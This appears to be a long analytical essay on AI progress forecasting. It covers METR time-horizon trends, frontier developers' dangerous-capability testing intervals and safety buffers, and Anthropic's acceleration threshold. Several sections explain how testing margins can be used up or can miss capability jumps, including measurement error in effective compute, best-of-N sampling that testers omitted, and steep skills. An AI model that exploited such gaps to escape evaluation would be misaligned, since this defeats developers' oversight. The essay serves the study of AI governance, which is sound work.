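Some forecasters expected growth to slow. In early 2026, researchers at the Wharton School fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons, but the next leading model's horizon was above the curve. METR itself does not fit S-curves, because the early part of one looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can greatly change the estimated ceiling. If the ceiling were 100 hours, the S-curve would be at 4.8 hours when the matching exponential reached 5. That difference is too small to measure, since METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about 5 hours, ran from 2.8 to 12 hours. By the time the exponential reached 160 hours, the S-curve would be at only 62. *METR time horizons now 10x year* also predicted a slower pace, in 2026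 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. METR's November figure shows no clear slowdown yet.

Other forecasters expected faster-than-exponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last, an unlimited number of doublings fits into 40 months. AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, included a path of this kind. A commenter in tdo's thread read its chart as forecasting a four-hour horizon at 80 percent success for the end of 2025. GPT-5 had reached 25 minutes at that success rate in August. In mid-January 2026, the longest measured horizon at 50 percent success was still Opus 4.5's, at about five hours. If its 80 percent horizon was shorter by the same factor as GPT-5's, it was about one hour, a quarter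 of the forecast.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found AI roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, several months earlier than in the AI 2027 scenario. The time-horizon curve was only one part of that scenario, so its failure does not refute the rest.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) checked an argument for very fast progress, under which the 50 percent horizon would have reached about eight hours by August 2025. The actual figure was a little over two hours. He still found that progress in 2025 was about 50 percent faster than its historical rate, with a doubling time of about 135 days.

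A careful forecast can go wrong quickly, as Cotra's did in 2026. In January the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for the recent speed-up and forecast a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

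METR's November figure of about 40 hours is at the 80th percentile of her first forecast and well below her second. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks and the year was not over. But the second forecast started from a single estimate with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the surprise that prompted it may have been partly measurement error. A forecaster who revises after every new model risks mistaking such errors for changes in the trend.

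Cotra also doubts that time horizons will mean much once they exceed a few weeks. A one-hour debugging task is hard to divide among several people, but a project that would take one person a month usually splits into parts. If AI agents can do 80-hour tasks and keep good records, a team of them might make steady progress on projects of almost any length, and the horizon would then grow much faster than the trend implies. She thinks this approach probably won't work fully, because dividing up a large project well is itself a long task.

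### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR chose tasks that software can score, with clear goals and little need for background knowledge. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR rated its tasks on 16 features that make real work messy. The average task has 3.2 of them, and none has more than 8. METR says that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it.

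For its November update, METR tested models on tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR picked these tasks because they resemble parts of AI research, so the poor results make a work-week horizon on programming tasks weak evidence that AI could run a research project for a week without help. That horizon is better evidence about dangers with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer system.

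The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is very large. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how AI performs inside their companies. He compares these with METR-style horizons that he converts from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the most capable model of September 2026, the converted horizon is 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying in-house horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

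Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. METR's own measurement allows a rough check. If the ratio between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons is the same as for GPT-5, a 50 percent horizon of one work week corresponds to an 80 percent horizon of about seven hours. That is roughly a quarter of Naam's 26.7 hours, but still about 36 times OpenAI's in-house figure. Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. This could explain some of the larger ratios, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold gaps, which compare the same models.

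The remaining objection is that some requests inside a company may be impossible for anyone to complete, perhaps because information or access is missing. If 15 percent of tasks are like this and success on the others follows GPT-5's curve, the 80 percent horizon falls by a factor of 5.5, while the 50 percent horizon falls by only about 1.5. If 20 percent are impossible, no model can have an 80 percent horizon. A comparison at 50 percent success would therefore be a fairer test of ability. Impossible tasks could account for much of the gap, depending on how many there are.

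If the gap is constant, real work would still follow the benchmark's trend, but with a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take about 18 months at METR's November rate. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is growing. The evidence is that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, warnings dated by METR's trend will be too early for any danger that depends on long, messy work. But four months is little more than one doubling at METR's rate, which is too short to establish a separate trend.

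## Testing at intervals: the assumption that capabilities rise smoothly

METR's reassurance of November 2025 had to hold for six months. AI companies extrapolate over similar periods when they decide how often to test their models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. If a model tests below the dangerous level, they assume that neither it nor its successor can pass that level before the next test. This margin argument extrapolates over a much shorter period than a forecast for 2030, but it has to hold every time, because a single unnoticed jump in ability can make it fail.

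### The step and the buffer

Anthropic (2023) put numbers on the argument in version 1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It also promised tests every three months, to catch gains from new tools and from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller scale). Anthropic aimed to set the warning threshold early enough that a model that had only just reached it would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

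Suppose a model would become dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, so the alarm level is 100. A model at 99 units passes. By the next test it has at most 396 units, which is far above the alarm level but about a third below the dangerous level. Under version 1, Anthropic would then pause training unless it already had the stronger safeguards in place. The scheme works as long as the buffer is larger than the most that effective compute can grow between tests. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the fourfold step between tests so that training could safely continue during testing.

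The time this allows depends on the growth rate. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a fourfold increase takes log 4 / log 10 = 0.60 years, or about seven months. At thirtyfold it takes about five months. The last row of the table uses the 81-fold growth that Anthropic gives as an example of doubled progress.

| Growth per year | Time to grow fourfold | Time to grow sixfold | Growth in six months |
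|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 7.2 months | 9.3 months | 3.2-fold |
| 30-fold | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 5.5-fold |
| 81-fold | 3.8 months | 4.9 months | 9-fold |

The company has about two months to finish its tests in the top row and about five weeks in the bottom one.

A single training run can use up the buffer much faster than these yearly average rates would. If a run lasts 100 days at a steady pace and ends with 16 times the effective compute of the last model tested, it passes the fourfold mark on about day 25 and the sixfold mark on about day 38, which leaves less than two weeks for the test. Tests during a run can also underestimate capabilities. Anthropic noted that an unfinished model lacks some of its fine-tuning and that its performance may not keep pace with compute. As the dispute over model sizing showed, a model also does better once its learning rate has finished falling.

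### How Anthropic's interval changed

Version 2, from October 2024, kept the fourfold step but extended the three-month limit to six months. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter limit had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. Anthropic (2026) adds on its page of policy updates that one round of tests under version 1 finished three days late because teams were still improving their methods.

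The longer, six-month limit changed which rule would usually take effect first. If growth is steady, the fourfold step comes before the six-month limit only if effective compute grows more than 16-fold a year, which is fourfold every six months. With a three-month limit, growth would have to exceed 256-fold a year for the fourfold step to come first.

Version 2 also dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but thought quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

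To know that an alarm will go off at one-sixth of the effective compute a dangerous ability requires, a company must know roughly what that requirement is before any model has the ability. The size of this buffer is therefore an extrapolation. Without an estimate of it, nobody can check whether testing at each fourfold increase in effective compute is frequent enough.

Anthropic replaced the fixed buffer with a required argument that each model was far enough from the dangerous levels. The argument had to include informal forecasts of how test results might change before the next full round. In version 2.2, Anthropic also allowed the officer in charge of the policy to set a step smaller than fourfold for a model just below a dangerous level.

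Version 3.0, from February 2026, has no effective-compute step. Anthropic instead publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those in the last report.

Anthropic (2026) attributed the rewrite partly to the difficulty of telling whether a model had reached a dangerous level. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial left the question open, partly because more powerful models existed by the time such studies ended. Anthropic also argued that it could not meet the strictest safeguards alone while competitors went ahead without them. Neither reason is specific to the fourfold step. But any margin depends on how far a model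 is below a dangerous level, and a company cannot tell that if it cannot tell whether the model has reached the level.

Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic also stopped implying it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. They report that one of the company's justifications was that the old rules gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause. The margin in version 1 protected people because an alarm stopped the training, but version 3.0 lets Anthropic report a high risk and still go ahead.

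Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, keeps the schedule of three to six months. Each report describes Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so its information may be seven months old when the next report appears. If effective compute grows thirtyfold a year, it rises about sevenfold in that time. The separate analyses partly cover this period, but Anthropic produces them only when it judges that a model is significantly more capable or more risky.

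### Early warnings at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind also set numerical testing intervals at first and later dropped them. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, it aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned "early warning evaluations" with a buffer large enough to cover the gap between rounds of testing. In version 2.0, from February 2025, Google DeepMind said it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly".

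Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) ties full assessments to releases. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first release to outsiders, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. It assesses a later version only if the added capabilities are enough to undermine the earlier case for accepting the model's risks. The buffer is a set of alert thresholds, which flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes the buffer too small, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust the thresholds. This is more flexible than a fixed step, but it works only if the company notices the acceleration in time, and outsiders have no number to check it against.

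OpenAI's counterpart is its Preparedness Framework, which Anthropic describes as broadly similar to its own policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the framework's second version among twelve such policies.

### What can use up the margin

A margin in effective compute requires a stable way to measure effective compute. In 2023 Anthropic proposed inferring it from a model's performance, for example its loss on a test set. Loss changes so slowly with compute that a small error in loss produces a large error in estimated compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, which has an exponent of −0.050, a fourfold increase in compute lowers loss by only about 7 percent. If the measured loss is 2 percent too high, it understates effective compute by a factor of 1.02^20, or about 1.5, which is the entire gap between the fourfold step and the sixfold buffer.

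By 2025 Anthropic planned to combine results from several datasets in relevant areas, such as coding and science, but called the measurement an open research question. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of algorithms showed that the choice of baseline also adds uncertainty.

The margin also shrinks if users can get more out of a model than the testers did. Under version 1, Anthropic counted a model as dangerous if extra training at less than 1 percent of the original cost could make it dangerous. Version 2.2 left some headroom for later improvements, though Anthropic admitted their effects were very hard to estimate.

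Even simple techniques can make a large difference. In its 2024 review, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic ones such as best-of-N sampling, in which a model makes several attempts and the best one counts. If a model succeeds in 5 percent of independent attempts and the user can recognise a success, ten attempts raise the chance of success to about 40 percent. This gain requires no further training, so it would not show up in a measure of training compute. Anthropic thought there was a low risk that its own tests had substantially underestimated capabilities.

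Even with a perfect measure and thorough testing, the argument fails if the dangerous skill rises too steeply. The table below compares two hypothetical skills that both start at a 1 percent success rate. Each time effective compute doubles, the odds of success double for the gradual skill and grow 32-fold for the steep one.

| Effective compute since the last test | Gradual skill | Steep skill |
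|---|---|---|
| 1 time | 1 percent | 1 percent |
| 2 times | 2 percent | 24 percent |
| 4 times | 4 percent | 91 percent |
| 6 times | 6 percent | 99 percent |

After a fourfold step, the gradual skill is still rare, but the steep one is already reliable, so testing the steep skill gives no useful warning. The company needs to test an easier skill that appears well before the dangerous one, and to know how far ahead the easier skill appears. More frequent tests also help. In 2023 Anthropic suggested that higher levels of risk might call for a test at every doubling, which would catch the steep skill at 24 percent.

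When such a jump comes only from all-or-nothing scoring, a developer can instead track the smoother progress on individual steps, if testers can test each step safely.

### The case for approximate continuity

Google DeepMind has published the fullest defence of the idea that large jumps are rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) bases the company's plans for artificial general intelligence partly on "approximate continuity", the assumption that general AI capabilities rise fairly smoothly and predictably with computing, data and research effort, without large jumps. Shah and colleagues therefore consider it acceptable to prepare for abilities that current trends point to, and to leave much more powerful systems for later. *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, a commentary on the paper, calls the assumption "scary as all hell".

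Capabilities could rise smoothly with the inputs to AI research and still leap within months, because the research effort itself may grow very quickly if AI systems take it over. Tests run after every fourfold increase in effective compute would then happen more often, but reports due every six months would not. If effective compute grew 81-fold a year, it would grow ninefold between reports, which is more than Anthropic's original buffer allowed. Shah and colleagues expect that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work for it to keep up.

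One historical argument for smooth progress is that large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are trying to improve. Research on such a technology splits into many smaller problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems are alternative routes to the same goal, total progress is the sum of many contributions, so one breakthrough changes it less. A search through the history of technology did find several jumps equal to more than a century of earlier progress on some measure. Because the search was extensive, the researcher who ran it still judged such a jump in AI to be relatively unlikely.

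The other evidence, from AI itself, is that ordinary scaling has tended not to produce sudden, large jumps on broad benchmarks. Unpredictable gains on narrow tasks are fairly infrequent, and performance almost never rises from chance to above 90 percent in one round of scaling. Shah and colleagues also consider the specific ways others have proposed a jump could happen, and find them unlikely.

Results on broad benchmarks support the assumption that general ability grows smoothly, but results on narrow tasks are more relevant to testing for a particular dangerous skill, and they are less reassuring. The finding that sudden jumps "almost never" occur applies to the tasks researchers have measured, and a company that tests for many dangerous skills over many model generations has many chances to encounter one. Past results are also better evidence about ordinary scaling than about changes of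 method. Shah and colleagues accept that a new training technique could bring a sudden improvement over existing models, though they think it unlikely.

Their argument does not require every skill to rise smoothly. They consider sudden improvements acceptable if they meet three conditions:

- They are not too large, so that a model does not go from incapable to reliable in one jump.
- They are not too frequent, so that developers can afford to deal with each one.
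- They are not too general, so that a jump in one skill leaves other skills as bottlenecks.

Frequent tests with a wide buffer handle moderate jumps in capability well. The most serious dangers that Shah and colleagues consider involve complex plans, and a model that succeeds at one part in four is unlikely to complete such a plan. The tests would probably detect its abilities at that stage.

The answer is weaker for an attacker who can easily try again, because a success rate of 24 percent gives a two-in-three chance of at least one success in four independent attempts. The argument about bottlenecks is also weaker when a model already has every skill that an attack needs except one, because a narrow jump in that skill is enough to make the whole attack possible. Testers therefore need to know which skills are still missing, as well as how the model scores overall.

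Shah and colleagues accept that less predictable progress requires wider margins and that, beyond some point, adequate protection becomes impractical. Shorter intervals can also leave too little time for thorough tests, which is why Anthropic gave up its three-month schedule. At thirtyfold annual growth, testing at every doubling would be even more frequent, with a full round about every two and a half months.

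## A trigger based on the rate of progress: Anthropic's acceleration threshold

A testing schedule built around one pace of progress stops giving protection if progress speeds up. Anthropic's current policy also contains a threshold that depends on the pace of progress. In November 2026, the company relied on a forecast to declare that it had met this threshold.

### What counts as a doubling

In version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated AI research. One is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has three conditions:

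- Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. It compares the new rate both with the rate it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help, over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or higher general productivity.
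- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress at the old rate in one year. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, because compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. Anthropic therefore warns that doubling the rate of progress is different from doubling researchers' productivity.

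### What one point on the index means

To measure the rate, Anthropic uses its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As the web page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index rests on item response theory, a statistical method that can also compare students who sat different exams. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. In a common version, the model's expected score on the benchmark is

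score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Software then looks for the values of C, D and a that best reproduce all the known results together. Two models that share no benchmarks can still be compared through others that overlap with both.

The table shows a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an a of 0.1.

| Model's index score | Expected benchmark score | Gain from one more index point |
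|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12 percent | 1.1 percentage points |
| 150 | 50 percent | 2.5 percentage points |
| 170 | 88 percent | 1.0 percentage point |
| 190 | 98 percent | 0.2 percentage points |

A benchmark that models have nearly mastered gives little information about which of them is stronger, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at exactly 130 and Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, at about 154, so the best public models gained a point roughly every three weeks. The ratio of two slopes does not depend on the unit, because changing the size of a point would change both slopes by the same factor. But using that ratio to compare rates of progress assumes that a point at 170 represents as much progress as a point at 140.

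Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results link these to Epoch AI's public data, so scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable. To look for an acceleration, Anthropic fits a line with one bend to the scores over time and divides the slope after the bend by the slope before it.

### METR's measurement

METR spent eleven weeks examining this acceleration from inside the company, from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR also reviewed scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, according to a passage from METR that Mowshowitz quotes.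 But Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models.

METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Some summaries use other baselines. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) compares the current pace with the pace a year earlier.

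| METR's estimate | Pace relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Main fit to Anthropic's index | 1.9, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The range of 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgement based on all its evidence, although some commentators have treated it as the statistical interval. METR suggests that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's index underrated its earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

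In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) reads the later trend in METR's chart as rising by about 29 points a year. Dividing that by 1.9, the ratio between the two slopes, gives an earlier slope of about 15 points a year.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but thinks that other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Readers cannot check this attribution. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the material could speed up other developers. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. One of the Anthropic researchers METR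 quotes favoured an explanation other than AI, but that explanation is redacted.

METR took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

### Why 1.9 does not settle the matter

The threshold is a ratio of 2, and METR's estimate is 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If 1.9 is the median and the errors above it follow a normal curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40 percent chance that the true ratio is 2 or more. That figure covers only statistical error, and the choice of analysis changes the estimate by more than the 0.1 between 1.9 and the threshold.

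A longer series of scores would help only slowly because, with a baseline of 15 points a year, ratios of 1.9 and 2 differ by only 1.5 points after a full year. Epoch AI's interval for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is almost nine points wide. Anthropic's index uses more benchmarks and may be more precise, but it also varies. Lifland (2026) reports a score of 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, while a commenter in the same thread found 177.12 in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which shares the same underlying model. The gap of 2.3 points equals about a month of progress at twice the baseline rate.

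The policy also refers to the rate of progress Anthropic would expect without AI's help, which complicates the baseline. Suppose the pace is 1.9 times the baseline and AI supplies 80 percent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be about 1.18 times the baseline, so AI has multiplied it by only 1.6. If the threshold strictly requires AI to double the pace, the measured pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the baseline, assuming AI still supplied 80 percent of the increase. Anthropic probably intends something looser, since it requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. But the two readings set very different thresholds, and a better index would not show which one applies.

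### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. According to METR, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. Anthropic had also relied on a small staff survey, in which it counted one missing answer as a negative one.

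In the August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators, which are meant to give earlier warning than benchmark scores, pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less firm. Its central estimate was slightly below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed 2. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than 2" is accurate for that number, but METR thought "roughly 2" would have told the public more.

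In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

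Zinner also traces how the wording changed in Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. In the first version, from October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On November 2 the company added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The amendment explicitly distinguished this basis from what the company had observed in current models.

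The card and the amendment are compatible, since the card concerns a single model and the amendment concerns the company's direction. Together they mean that an extrapolation triggered the commitment. A good reason to allow this is that benchmark scores for a finished model reflect research done months before, so a company that waits for scores to clearly accelerate will act after much of the faster research has taken place.

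The drawback is that outsiders have little to check. Anthropic did not name the future models, say how much acceleration it expected from them, or give a date. METR says it saw forecasts for future models but could not describe them. Even if the measured ratio stays at 1.9 for another six months, the determination could still be correct.

The practical effect is also uncertain. Anthropic plans several measures for this threshold, including ambitious security research and complete logs of its critical AI development work. AI would search these logs for signs of misconduct by staff or models. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but does not commit to following them on its own. Another rule requires an outside review whenever a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Anthropic did not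 name a model in its November determination, so it is unclear whether any current model counts. On November 10 the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

### Is AI behind the faster pace?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold and that the acceleration may reinforce itself. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

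Cotra's argument starts from the premise that researchers' labour drives only part of AI progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms requires both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally, research output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold increase in output takes four to nine times as much effective labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easier ones. She therefore guesses that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten.

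On this account, progress needs more and more help from AI just to stay at the new rate, because the number of human researchers grows no faster than before. If better models provide more help than that, each improvement speeds up the next. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of this leads to superintelligence within a year.

She derives the tenfold figure by assuming that AI produced most of the speed-up, so it does not independently support her claim about the cause. Anthropic's staff gave a similar estimate of about twelvefold, but METR noted in its May review that people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

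The LessWrong writer nostalgebraist gives a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time developers began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nostalgebraist attributes this to an acceleration at OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when they did so by a similar amount, with roughly steady progress before and after. If reasoning training had doubled the pace and AI-assisted research had doubled it again, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did before both. Each company has had only one doubling, so Anthropic's may be the same gain from reasoning training, arriving later.

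This objection applies to the doubling as well as its cause. If Anthropic should have expected reasoning training to double its pace without AI's help, then the expected rate is close to the observed one and the ratio is near 1. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this reading, because OpenAI's earlier gains would raise the baseline.

Evidence published in December complicates it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists three models with almost the same loss. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on Anthropic's index, its October 2024 successor 133, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 140. So training after pretraining was already adding a good deal of capability at Anthropic by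 early 2025, well before the break. But OpenAI's gain was larger, from 127 for GPT-4o to 142.5 for its reasoning model o1 at about the same loss. Anthropic may have made part of the gain early and the rest in late 2025.

Both explanations could also be right at different times. Anthropic was fairly confident in August that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speed-up, but it considered its models a key factor in keeping the faster trend going. If one cause fades as another takes over, the index can keep rising in a straight line with no visible sign of the change.

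### A jump or a new slope

A single large improvement can also look like an acceleration. Suppose the true slope stays at 15 points a year, but a new, larger model adds six points halfway through the year after the break. A fitted line that can bend at the break but cannot jump will then rise by about 22 points a year, for a ratio of 1.45. With another year of data and no further jump, the ratio would fall to 1.28. The jump would have to be about 12 points to produce a ratio of 1.9 in the first year without any change in slope.

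Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a family larger than Opus, is the obvious candidate. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue it was a one-time jump in an otherwise unchanged trend. He thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out because they follow a steeper slope. Adding the latest of these models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9.

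dprkay used Claude Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's chart in several ways. A fit with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a change of slope matched the points well, with a later slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Starting the new slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for the model to affect research, gave 1.69. Opus models alone rose by 34.8 points a year, perhaps because Anthropic could train them on output from the stronger Mythos models. That rate cannot last alongside a slower Mythos trend, since the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones.

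These fits come from one person's reading of a chart with few points and wide error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that the pattern may be noise, but they still weaken the case that the data show a doubling in the pace of progress. A jump alone fits the data poorly. A jump combined with a moderate acceleration fits about as well as METR's bend and implies that the pace has lastingly increased by a factor of less than 2. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2 times.

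### What a doubling would imply

The policy's third condition concerns the future, and a doubling caused by AI does not automatically satisfy it. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) regards METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because AI is better at research than he had realised and is improving faster. He sees only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it produces superintelligence, even with a fixed amount of compute.

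He divides the feedback loop into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. As a simplified example, suppose a 1 percent gain in capability adds 2 percent to labour, each 1 percent of labour adds 0.5 percent to effort, and each 1 percent of effort adds 0.8 percent to capability. The original gain then produces a further gain of 0.8 percent, and the loop dies out. If each 1 percent of effort instead added 1.2 percent to capability, the further gain would be 1.2 percent and the loop would accelerate.

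Davidson thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. On the second stage, a doubling driven by labour alone counts against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments makes extra labour nearly useless, though compute could still become the limit later. His view of the third stage changed only slightly. His division also applies if nostalgebraist is right that AI did not cause the speed-up. In that case, ordinary research effort produced more progress than expected, which is evidence that the third stage is stronger. Either way, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster, even if progress does not keep accelerating.

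### Data that could separate the explanations

Anthropic's index would follow a different path under each reading. In the table, the assumed slope rises from 15 points a year before the break to 28.5 points a year, or 1.9 times as much, by October 2026.

| Slope after October 2026 | Gain in six months | Gain in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to the old rate | 7.5 points | 15 points |
| Stays at the new rate | 14 points | 29 points |
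| Rises steadily and doubles over the year | 18 points | 43 points |

The top row is what we would expect from a lone jump, the middle row is what we would expect if nostalgebraist's explanation is right, and the bottom row is roughly what we would expect from Cotra's compounding. After six months, the lower two rows differ by only about four points, too little to distinguish reliably with a few scores. After a year, they should be easy to tell apart.

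Early results are evidence against a return to the old rate. The internal model in Kaplan's post scored 186.3, and a commenter in Lifland's thread calculated that Anthropic's best internal score had risen by 4.5 points in about two months. That is equivalent to 27 points a year, close to the rate METR measured.

The index cannot show whether AI or a new training method is keeping the slope steady, but other measurements could. OpenAI has already had its gain from reasoning training, so a second acceleration there would be hard to explain as late adoption of that method. Pretraining loss could also help distinguish the two explanations, because it should fall faster than its old trend if AI is speeding up research in general, while better reinforcement learning alone would not affect it.

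Another test is to look for the 2025 break at Anthropic on tasks that recent training has not targeted. If the break appears there, a broader cause becomes more likely. Epoch AI looked for the 2024 break in four measures and found none in WeirdML V2, where models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on tasks of this kind.

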